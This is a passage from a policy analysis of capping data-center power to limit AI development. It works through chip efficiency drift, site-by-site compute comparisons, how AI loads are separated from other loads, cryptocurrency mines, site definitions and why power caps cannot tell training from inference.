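These figures all count raw operations, which understates the gain for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which is running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Agentic inference depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, and newer hardware has improved at both. Combined with the 1.4-fold gain in energy efficiency, these figures imply that the agentic work a megawatt can support may have grown about 2.5 times in that year. One year's data can't establish a trend, but a cap meant to limit fleets of AI agents would need to account for this kind of growth.

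### How a fixed cap drifts

If compute per megawatt grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, a fixed power cap allows 1.96 times the original compute after two years and 5.4 times after five. To hold compute constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by 29% each year. With Pilz and colleagues' figure of 1.34, compute under a fixed cap doubles in 2.4 years, and the required annual cut is 25%.

Compute can still grow substantially under a power cap, though far more slowly than without one. If the largest site's compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would be 36 times as large after three years, compared with 2.7 times if the site's power were frozen. The compute used to train leading language models has grown even faster, about five times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A developer with frozen power could keep up that pace only by training for longer, keeping its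 chips busier or joining more sites together.

As hardware improves, the compute allowed under a power cap also grows more slowly than under a cap on the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues found that computing speed per chip in the leading systems rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, faster than energy efficiency, because newer chips also draw more power. Under a fixed limit on the number of chips, compute would double in about 18 months. Limits on FLOP or FLOP/s allow the same compute as hardware improves, and so does a limit on H100-equivalents, because a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

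Operators benefit from the rise in compute per megawatt only when they install new chips. A moratorium on all new data centers would still let them replace the servers in old ones, and scarce power would give them a reason to. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, refitting a building with new servers and networks costs about two-thirds as much as building a new one. Older halls may also need new wiring and cooling for denser racks, so the rise in compute per megawatt would probably lag a year or two behind the newest chips.

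The same arithmetic applies to a cap on new connections. In the earlier example, a country that started at 30 GW and added 5 GW a year had 1.5 times as much power after three years. If operators leave their old chips in place and each year's new sites are 1.4 times as efficient as the previous year's, compute doubles. If they instead replace all their older chips with the newest ones, compute rises to about four times its starting level.

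### The same building, ten times the compute

Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, in three operational buildings of 79 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026. Epoch AI expects two more buildings of the same size by mid-2028, which would bring the site to 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. Compute would grow 4.5 times and power 1.7 times, so more efficient chips would raise the site's compute per megawatt 2.7 times.

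| Building | Opens | H100-equivalents on 79 MW | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | mid-2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The fifth building alone would have twice the compute of today's campus. If a law capped the site's power at its present 237 MW, and Google refitted the three existing buildings with the chips that Epoch AI expects in the fifth, the site would reach about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, six times its present compute.

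The projections are uncertain. In June, Epoch AI projected that Omaha would reach about 320,000 H100-equivalents in July 2027. Three months later, it had moved the final date back a year and nearly tripled the total. The delay presumably explains much of the increase, since a building that opens later can take newer chips, although Epoch AI also raised its figure for the buildings already open. When a cap slows construction, the delayed building holds more compute per megawatt when it opens, so the developer loses less compute than it would if chips had not improved.

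### A forbidden training run on 100 megawatts

Drift matters most when a power cap is supposed to back up a limit on training. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. For scale, Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The time that a run needs is

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak computing speed × utilization)

The 100 MW site with H100s has a peak speed of 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization it delivers 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 4.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 500 days. In 8-bit arithmetic the same site needs 250 days. Epoch AI counts a training run's operations regardless of format. Under a treaty that did the same, a developer could reach the limit in half the time by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. Since real runs may mix formats, about a year is a fair estimate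 for H100s.

Chips three times as efficient cut the time to between 85 and 170 days. Such chips are close. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 the whole Omaha campus will average about three times as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 1 had when it opened. If a government had set the cap at 100 MW because a forbidden run would take a year, long enough for inspectors to notice it, the run would now take three to six months. The government would have to lower the cap to about 33 MW to restore the original margin.

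### Equal megawatts, unequal compute

So far the comparison has been between years. At any one time, the compute per megawatt also varies between sites, as these estimates from 2026 show:

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| Omaha (Google) | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 |
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 276,000 | 340 MW | 810 |
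| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 | 910 MW | 760 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |

Compute per megawatt varies widely even among American sites. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had nearly the same IT power at the dates in the table, but Colossus 2 had 60% more compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows the effect of older chips within one company. That site still runs a mixture of H100s and newer chips and gets about 30% less compute per megawatt than its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has since grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with nearly the same compute per megawatt as before.

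The difference between countries is larger and harder for the parties to ignore. The Chinese technology company Huawei fills its Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, with its own Ascend chips. Based on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus delivers about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, so Colossus 2 gets 2.5 times as much compute from the same power. The Huawei campus had 18% of Colossus 2's power and 7% of its compute.

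Peak speeds may overstate how much compute Horinger gets in practice. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which makes it harder for developers to get close to the theoretical maximum. It expects Chinese companies to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Some other Chinese data centers use Nvidia chips, and a site that used only those would not have this software problem.

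By 2028 the gap could be much wider. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW, or about 400 per megawatt, which is lower than today. The drop is odd for a site adding newer chips, and may partly reflect how Epoch AI estimated the last building's chips and power. Epoch AI's data give Hyperion, the site Meta is building in Louisiana, about 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,676 MW at the start of 2028. That is about 2,200 per megawatt, five and a half times Horinger's figure. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's weakness partly to its lack of access to manufacturing processes beyond the 5 to 7 nanometer class. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that design isn't due until 2030.

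An equal cap in megawatts would favor the United States. If each country had 10 GW of IT power at the 2026 ratios, the United States would have about 12 million H100-equivalents, and China would have about 5 million if it relied on Huawei chips. The cap would also restrict the resource that China can supply most easily. China generates about twice as much power as the United States, according to Epoch AI, and could otherwise offset weaker chips by building more data centers.

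Chinese negotiators would probably ask for more megawatts, perhaps 2.5 for each American one. The United States would have reason to refuse, because if China later bought Nvidia chips in large numbers, or if Huawei caught up, the same allowance would give China 2.5 times the American compute. The parties could instead set a different allowance for each type of chip, but then they would be limiting compute, and inspectors would have to identify the chips in every building, whereas a simple power cap might need only a meter at the site boundary.

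### A cap that falls on a schedule

The simplest way to offset rising chip efficiency is for the agreement to lower the cap each year. A cap that starts at 100 MW and falls 29% a year would be 71 MW after one year, 51 after two, 36 after three and 19 after five. Operators who always installed the newest chips could keep their compute constant, and nobody could increase it as long as efficiency rose by no more than a factor of 1.4 a year. Limits on uranium enrichment face a similar problem as centrifuges improve.

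The objection to lowering a power cap as chips become more efficient is that the parties would have to agree on how fast efficiency is rising. Their answer would depend on the number format, on whether they used peak or achieved speed, and on whether they tracked the best chip on the market or the average one in use. A country with better chips would want a low official rate, because its allowance would then fall more slowly. Data on its newest chips might also be hard to get. Pilz and colleagues had limited coverage of Google's accelerators because Google uses them internally and publishes little about where they are.

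A schedule can still work with a rough figure. If the cap falls on the assumption of a yearly rate of 1.4 but the true rate is 1.6, as at Omaha, permitted compute would be about 30% above the target after two years and nearly double it after five. If the true rate were 1.34, permitted compute would fall to about 80% of the target after five years. These errors are small compared with growth of 3.3 times a year. A fixed schedule with a review every two years would keep them small and avoid a yearly argument between the parties. Much of the evidence for a review is public, since chip makers publish specifications to attract customers and Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators.

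The cost to operators seems a stronger objection. Efficiency improves only for those who buy new chips. An operator that kept its old ones would lose 29% of its compute each year along with its power, and would have to leave part of each building empty. Most owners would want to recover the cost of their chips before replacing them. The parties could avoid this by starting with a lower cap and keeping it fixed. If the cap were half the power that the target compute now requires, the compute it allows would reach the target in about two years, and no operator would have to shut down equipment in the meantime. That is only a short delay, though, and the initial cut would be harder to negotiate.

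A uniform schedule would also hurt China more than the United States. If Huawei's chips improved little by 2028, as the Horinger projection suggests, a Chinese site under the falling cap would lose half its compute in two years, while an American site with new chips would lose none. The schedule can correct for the drift among countries with access to the same chips, but it would widen the existing gap between the United States and China. A joint agreement would need either separate schedules or a trade that gave China access to better chips, and American governments have so far wanted to restrict that access.

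### Better algorithms

Every limit on compute also weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, for example by improving the model's design or choosing its data better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking any agreement on AI. It weakens both a power cap and a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because the largest run that either one allows produces a more capable model each year.

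Better algorithms and more efficient hardware both weaken a power cap. Suppose better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. With hardware efficiency also rising 1.4-fold a year, each megawatt would achieve 2.8 times as much every year, and the cap would have to fall by 64% a year to hold ability constant. A 100 MW cap would be down to about 13 MW after two years and under 5 MW after three. The parties would also find algorithmic progress harder to measure than hardware progress. Chips come with published specifications, but developers can keep a better training method secret, and neither a power meter nor an inspection of the chips would reveal it.

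## Telling AI from other loads on the same site

The case for a power cap depends on the counted power going to AI, but in 2025 only about a third of the world's data-center electricity did. The rest ran websites, bank systems, video streaming and file storage, sometimes in the same buildings as AI chips. A cap on all data-center power therefore leaves AI room to grow by displacing other uses, while a cap on AI power alone requires inspectors to look inside the data centers.

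### What else uses the power

Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage takes around 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling takes about 7% at the efficient sites of the largest cloud companies and over 30% at less efficient corporate ones.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers running in American data centers in 2024 had AI accelerators. In colocation halls, one tenant may install AI servers beside another's payroll system. Cryptocurrency mines also fill buildings with computers and fans, but their machines do no AI work.

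### AI's share and how analysts estimate it

National statistics don't separate AI from other data-center loads. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) notes that its data do not allow an estimate for AI alone. Companies seldom publish the split either, so analysts estimate it from hardware. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, starts from the packaging capacity of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, because most advanced accelerators have to go through that manufacturing step.

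Smith and colleagues start from market researchers' counts of the servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship. They assume that an accelerated server lasts five years, which gives the number in operation, and multiply that number by the average power of each type of server. Storage, networking and cooling come on top. The average power of a server is

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

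They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that servers running finished models will be 20% utilized in 2030. A 10 kW server that drew its full rating when busy would then average 3.6 kW. One of their scenarios uses 30% for both assumptions, which gives 5.1 kW and raises the estimate for all American data centers in 2030 by 21%. Some industry experts thought idle draw could reach 50% of rated power, while a hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported 20%.

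The IEA estimates that data centers focused on AI used 155 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to the data scientist Hannah Ritchie in *How much electricity does AI consume?*. The research firm Gartner (2026) also gives a global estimate, but it counts AI servers wherever they are and lists cooling separately.

| Estimate | What it counts as AI | AI electricity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world, 2025 | AI-focused data centers, with cooling | 155 of 485 TWh | 32% |
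| Gartner, world, 2025 | AI servers, without cooling | 95 of 447 TWh | 21% |
| Gartner, world, 2026 (forecast) | AI servers, without cooling | 175 of 565 TWh | 31% |
| IEA, world, 2030 (projection) | AI-focused data centers, with cooling | about 465 of 950 TWh | 49% |
| Smith and colleagues, US, 2030 (projection) | AI servers, without cooling | about 357 of 649 TWh | 55% |

Most of the gap between the two 2025 figures comes from cooling. If Gartner's cooling and other overhead is divided among server types in proportion to their power, AI's share rises to 33% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This slightly overstates AI's share, because AI halls use less overhead per watt of computing. Smith and colleagues put the PUE of American facilities that serve AI at about 1.15, against 1.45 for all data centers. If the IEA's growth rates for 2025 held through 2026, AI's share would be 41%. The true share for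 2026 is probably in the low to mid 40s.

AI's share for 2025 is similar when estimated from power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that AI had 30 GW at the end of that year, which is 29% of Gartner's 104 GW figure for worldwide data-center power demand.

AI's share of electricity consumption is rising because other loads are nearly flat. Gartner puts growth in consumption at 84% for AI servers in both 2025 and 2026, and at about 1% for conventional servers. The IEA found slower growth for AI-focused data centers, at 50% in 2025.

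### Three ways to count, on one campus

Suppose a campus draws 200 MW at full load, including cooling, at a PUE of 1.25. Ordinary cloud halls take 90 MW, a rented hall 40 MW, a cryptocurrency mine 30 MW and a hall of AI servers 40 MW. The rented hall's load includes 10 MW of AI servers run by tenants, and the cloud halls' load includes 5 MW of AI servers run by the cloud company, so AI takes 55 MW in total.

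Three years later the operator has closed the mine and moved much of the ordinary cloud work elsewhere. The campus still draws 200 MW, but AI now uses 160 MW of it, with 120 in the AI halls, 30 in the rented hall and 10 in the cloud halls.

| What the parties count | Now | Three years later | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power | 200 MW | 200 MW | meters at the site boundary |
| Power to declared AI halls | 40 MW | 120 MW | meters inside, and checks on every other hall |
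| AI power inferred from chips | 55 MW | 160 MW | a count of the chips, by type |

The operator has complied with a 200 MW cap on all power, even though the power used for AI has nearly tripled. If efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year and all the AI chips are new, AI compute has grown about eightfold.

AI can crowd out other computing only up to a point. If the world had frozen data-center electricity at its 2025 level, AI could at most have tripled its consumption by displacing everything else. Gartner expects AI servers to use 2.7 times as much electricity in 2027 as in 2025, so even complete displacement would have made room for little more than two years of forecast growth. Real displacement would stop well short of that, because banks and hospitals would pay a lot to keep their systems running. The room for growth also shrinks as AI's share rises. At the 55% that Smith and colleagues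 project for American data centers in 2030, AI servers could grow by a factor of 1.8 at most. A cap on total power therefore limits AI only loosely today but would limit it more tightly each year, though part of the burden would fall on other users.

A cap on only the AI halls spares the site's other users, but it works only if the operator keeps AI servers in the halls it has declared for AI. On this campus, the AI meters cover 40 of the 55 MW, so an operator could hold the declared hall at 40 MW and install new accelerators in the cloud halls without changing the AI meter's reading. Dense racks would be a clue, since a standard Nvidia rack draws about ten times as much power as an ordinary one, but the operator could spread the same servers over many racks. Chillers that serve several halls cause a smaller problem, because the parties have to agree on how much of the cooling power to count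 as AI. Capping only the halls' IT power would avoid that dispute.

Inferring AI power from the chips catches accelerators in every hall. Epoch AI's method amounts to

AI power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 1.74 × PUE

where 1.74 combines the earlier multipliers for servers (1.53) and other IT equipment (1.14). If all the AI servers on the campus used H100s, rated at 700 watts, there would be about 35,800 of them. The formula then gives about 55 MW. The factor of 1.74 comes from one Nvidia design, so it is less reliable for other makers' chips.

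The count has to come from inside the campus, because an overhead view would show cooling equipment for all 160 MW of its IT power, and heat from a mail server looks the same as heat from a GPU. A building's appearance can also lead observers to underestimate its AI capacity. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

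Once inspectors have counted the chips, converting the count to megawatts adds error but no information, so the parties might as well cap the chips instead. Power readings are still useful for checking the operator's declaration. If the AI hall is declared to hold 26,000 H100s, it should never draw much more than 40 MW, and a reading of 60 MW would mean the operator had installed more hardware than it declared.

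### Cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin mines are the loads that most resemble AI. Their machines earn new coins by being the first to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The US Energy Information Administration tried to count American mines from company reports, trade publications and news articles, and its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137. It gives maximum power figures for only 101 of them, which add up to 10,275 MW, so the total for all 137 must be higher.

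The 101 cryptocurrency mining sites average about 100 MW each, so many are in the same size class as AI campuses. The operators of two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, estimated that each mine could need up to 500 MW. Average load as a share of capacity wouldn't separate a mine from an AI campus either. The EIA used 80% as a rough figure for mines, and Epoch AI gives 60% to 80% as typical for large AI data centers.

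Outsiders can measure the electricity used by cryptocurrency mining only loosely. From the worldwide computing power of the Bitcoin network, the agency estimated that American mining used between 25 and 91 TWh in 2023, while its list of sites implied about 70 TWh. Smith and colleagues, who leave mining out, estimate that all other American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, so including mines would add between 13% and 47% to the American total. Other analysts do include them. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lists cryptocurrency among the causes of data-center growth. Two countries that signed the same cap could therefore differ on whether mining counts toward it.

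Cryptocurrency mines are hard to track, according to the EIA, because they range from single workstations to enormous halls, many operators move containers of machines to wherever power is cheap, and some mines connect directly to a power plant. The agency then tried to make 82 companies report on 150 sites, according to E&E News' *Unsolved mystery*, but it has since discontinued the survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

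A developer who declares an AI hall as a cryptocurrency mine is a bigger threat to a power cap than an inspection wasted on a real mine. Detailed meter readings would help inspectors tell the two apart. Many miners shut down when electricity prices jump, which an AI company with expensive chips has less reason to do. AI halls also show repeated load swings of more than half their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. Mining machines work independently, so they should draw a steadier load. But operators are adding batteries to smooth the swings from AI halls, so a meter at the site boundary might miss them.

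Inspectors inside a site can quickly tell Bitcoin mining from AI, because Bitcoin machines use chips that can do nothing else. Owners can convert mines to AI, though, so the finding may be out of date by the next visit.

### Where one site ends and another begins

A per-site cap needs a legal definition of a site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart. The rule is already in use, but Epoch AI designed it for a database whose subjects had no reason to game it. A developer could avoid a cap by building its next hall 11 km away, and a signal would take about 55 microseconds to travel between the halls by fiber.

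Distance alone is a bad test of whether data centers belong to the same site, because it would merge neighboring campuses owned by rivals. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta and Google have campuses directly across the road from each other, and each company is aiming for 1 GW in central Ohio by the end of 2026, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, published in the newsletter measuredai.

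Ownership is easier to manipulate. The Uptime Institute (2026) expects gigawatt campuses to consist of several very large facilities whose tenants can share substations, fiber and power generation. A developer could put each building in a separate company and describe one campus as ten sites. It is also unclear whose ownership should count. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of a data center at Abilene that OpenAI uses, and notes that such arrangements are often secret. A cautious drafter would treat all buildings that share an ultimate owner, an operator, a main user of the chips or a substation as one site. This would sometimes merge sites that have little to do with each other, but the parties could correct those mistakes case by case.

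Any threshold also gives developers a reason to build just below it. Twenty sites of 49 MW would all fall below New York's 50 MW threshold and together draw 980 MW, about as much as one of the largest campuses in the world. Splitting a project adds costs because each site needs its own land, permits and grid connection, and smaller buildings tend to have a worse PUE. These costs seem small compared with the price of the servers.

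Linking such sites by network defeats a per-site cap. In the simplest setup, each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. If the model has a trillion adjustable numbers stored in 16 bits each, a full set of changes takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link of 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds, so sites that did this every three minutes would lose about 1% of their time. Exchanging changes less often than at a single site can make training less efficient, so the real slowdown would be larger, but it would have to be very large to make a per-site cap effective. Running a finished model requires no such link, because each site can answer its own users.

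Developers may need to link several sites for one training run even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, well above the 1.4 million that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 in 2026. A rule that treated networked buildings as one site wouldn't help much, since cloud companies already connect their data centers with fast fiber for ordinary reasons.

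A national cap doesn't have this problem, because ten linked 100 MW sites use 1,000 MW of the country's allowance, just as one large site would. A company could still link sites in several countries, but if all of them have caps, the combined power can't exceed the sum of the allowances. The remaining gap is countries outside the agreement. Smith and colleagues found no data on how many of the custom AI chips designed by American companies are abroad, and assumed that all were in the United States.

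### How much inspection could settle

At a large declared campus built only for AI, a boundary meter would measure little besides AI power. On a mixed campus, inspectors would have to go through every hall, but accelerators are easy to recognize when someone can open the rack and read the model number. Inspectors would find the 15 MW that the hall meters missed on the imaginary campus in their first thorough visit. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras, which could show whether new racks arrive between visits.

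Rented halls would be harder to inspect because the operator may have no right to open its tenants' cabinets, so the agreement would have to bind tenants as well as operators. Small sites are the biggest weakness, since lowering the power threshold increases the number of buildings to visit. Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute.

Any inspection of the hardware would leave some ambiguity about which servers are AI servers. Smith and colleagues include a class of servers that have only ordinary processors, with extra memory and faster networking. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such processors out of their analysis. Leaving them out of a cap would probably do little harm, because they are unsuited to most training.

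The larger uncertainty is what the AI chips are being used for. Ritchie works through an IEA calculation that assumes people send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Those queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Training accounts for some of the rest, but she thinks the most plausible explanation is AI in other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Inspectors could confirm that all of this power goes to AI chips, but a cap would count power used by an advertising system the same as power used by the most advanced model.

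## Why a power cap cannot separate training from inference

The fourth premise is that capping the power available to AI also limits its dangerous uses. Several of the proposals compared earlier treat training as the main danger and ban training runs above a set size, but a power cap can't single out training. Training and inference run on the same chips in the same buildings, operators can move capacity between them in hours or days, and a limit in megawatts applies only to the total. Uranium agreements can cap the enrichment level of a plant's output, but the electricity used for training is no different from the electricity used for inference.

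### The same machines do both jobs

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW installation at Meta with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs that can run either training or inference. Meta's engineers planned its power supply around pre-training, the largest stage of training, because that draws the most power. A building that can train a model therefore has more than enough wiring and cooling to serve users.

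Switching chips from training to inference happens mostly in software. Training jobs regularly save their progress to storage, so an operator can stop one and resume it later. To serve users, the machines then need a copy of a finished model, which takes up about 2 terabytes if the model has a trillion parameters. In Meta's cluster, 72 GPUs together have 14.4 terabits per second of general network capacity and could in principle receive that copy in just over a second. Storage systems are slower, and a company would also have to test the new setup and redirect users' requests to it. Switching a large block of chips would probably take hours or days, because nobody has to rewire anything.

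Moving from inference to training is harder if the site's builders planned only for inference. Large training jobs need a second, faster network linking the GPUs, and a company that planned only to serve users could leave most of it out. In Meta's cluster, this network takes 8% to 9% of the power. But companies have good reason to keep their capacity flexible. Anthropic spent years building software that decides which of its workloads run on which chips, across several cloud providers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

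Capacity also moves between companies. Anthropic has signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, so a site whose owner trains its own models can run a competitor's models. Neither kind of change would affect the site's compliance with a power cap.

### What the two loads look like

In a large training job, thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data, then all pause to exchange results before the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows that GPUs draw close to their rated maximum while they compute and can fall close to idle power while they communicate. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, puts the drop at about 80% for an H100, within milliseconds. In a job on 50,000 H100s, the power draw of the GPUs alone would swing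 by about 28 MW.

The power swings repeat every second or so in some jobs and every few tens of seconds in others. In a job that Choukse and colleagues recorded on H100 racks, most were between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Grid monitors have linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Swings at these rates can cause vibrations in turbine shafts and oscillations along transmission lines. In 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida, whose output was varying by about 200 MW, caused a grid oscillation that stopped only when its operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the power draw of large training jobs could vary by much more.

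Inference draws steadier power than training from second to second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that operators may spread inference over smaller groups of synchronized servers, which reduces the fluctuations. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also finds that inference doesn't create the patterns seen in training. Its load should instead rise while users are awake and fall at night. This daily cycle is probably a weak signal at most sites, because a popular service has users in many time zones and the operator can fill quiet hours with other work.

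An ordinary billing meter would miss the difference between training and inference loads, because a load that swings once a second goes through 900 cycles in each 15-minute reading. To detect swings of up to 3 cycles per second, inspectors would need a meter that takes more than six readings a second.

### Smoothing removes the difference

Even a fast meter would help identify training only if operators let training's power swings reach it, and utilities want those swings removed. A utility may limit how quickly a customer's load can rise or fall, and how much it can vary at frequencies that damage equipment. According to *EasyRider*, some recent data-center projects were not approved because of the instability that training can cause.

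Choukse and colleagues examined three remedies. The first, software called Firefly, gives a GPU meaningless calculations to do whenever its real work pauses. It slows training by less than 5% but wastes energy. The second, a hardware feature of the GB200, keeps each GPU above a minimum power level. In a simulation using their recorded job, a floor of 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The third puts energy storage in each rack, which charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute. This wastes little energy but costs more to install.

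Operators already use such methods. Meta's version fills the gaps with up to 800 watts of artificial load per GPU. On a cluster that filled an entire Meta data-center region, it removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. Engineers turn it on with a single setting. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company could test quickly on real training jobs. Oracle considers the smoothing hardware in newer Nvidia racks impractical in the long run because it lasts only one or two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues were more optimistic about its lifespan.

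With rack storage, a meter next to the chips would still record the swings. Software smoothing changes the power the chips draw, so even that meter would show a nearly flat load. Inspectors couldn't treat a flat load as suspicious, since honest operators also have to smooth their loads to satisfy their utilities.

Mixed workloads also make training harder to distinguish from inference. On a 200 MW campus, a training job on 10,000 H100s would change the total load by about 5.6 MW, or 3%, even with no smoothing. Some operators may also shift work to suit the grid, so a dip in load might reflect only grid conditions. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a project in which AI data centers cut their power use at peak demand while protecting priority work. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors would likely find it difficult to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power use if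 a government were determined to cheat. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labeled examples to learn from.

Checks inside the data center could do more to distinguish training from inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which operators declare what their chips did and inspectors test the declarations, for example by rerunning a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. Power readings would help confirm that operators had declared all their computing. Another option, which Scher and Thiergart find especially promising, is to limit data flow in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group can answer text queries but can't efficiently join a large training run. Much of this technology still needs years of development.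 These checks would also require access to the chips, which a power cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Inference inside development

Even if inspectors could see exactly which chips were training and which were running finished models, they would still miss part of the development process, because developers now use inference to make new models. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model toward those that scored well. Developers also use existing models to write text and worked solutions, called synthetic data, for training new models.

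Inference for customers can also produce training data. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on them (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). For Anthropic, generating those answers was inference for users.

AI systems that carry out research make training and inference even harder to separate. An agent that writes code and runs experiments for a developer is doing inference, often with a model that the developer also sells. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

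Regulators who capped only training power would have to decide whether this inference counts toward the cap. If they excluded it, developers could do a growing share of their work outside the cap. If they included it, inspectors would have to distinguish a model's practice attempts from its answers to customers, even though the chips perform much the same calculations for both.

### How companies divide their compute

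The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small share of the company's compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development the year before, including roughly $500 million on final training runs, and another $1.8 billion or so on inference for users. That puts final runs at about 7% of the total. Denain and Wu did the same analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both disclosed their spending in order to go public.

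| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for the company's video models, and without them the share would be about 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments use chips less efficiently. For a power cap, though, spending may be the better guide, since a rented chip takes up power capacity even when idle.

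A new model's final training run can use less compute than its predecessor's even when developing the model takes more compute overall. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The company had 1.9 GW at the end of that year. If final runs still took 9.6% of R&D compute, they would have used about 5% of the total, or an average of 90 MW. The estimates include no similar breakdown for Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose shares could be quite different.

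### A lab that loses half its power

Imagine a lab that has 1,000 MW and divides it as OpenAI seems to have done. It uses 500 MW to serve users, 450 MW for experiments and other development, and 50 MW for final training runs, averaged over a year. A new law then limits it to 500 MW. All of the following responses would comply:

| Response | Final runs | Other development | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
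| Before the cap | 50 MW | 450 MW | 500 MW |
| Cut everything by half | 25 MW | 225 MW | 250 MW |
| Protect the final run | 50 MW | 200 MW | 250 MW |
| Double the final run | 100 MW | 150 MW | 250 MW |
| Protect all development | 50 MW | 450 MW | 0 MW |
| Stop development | 0 MW | 0 MW | 500 MW |

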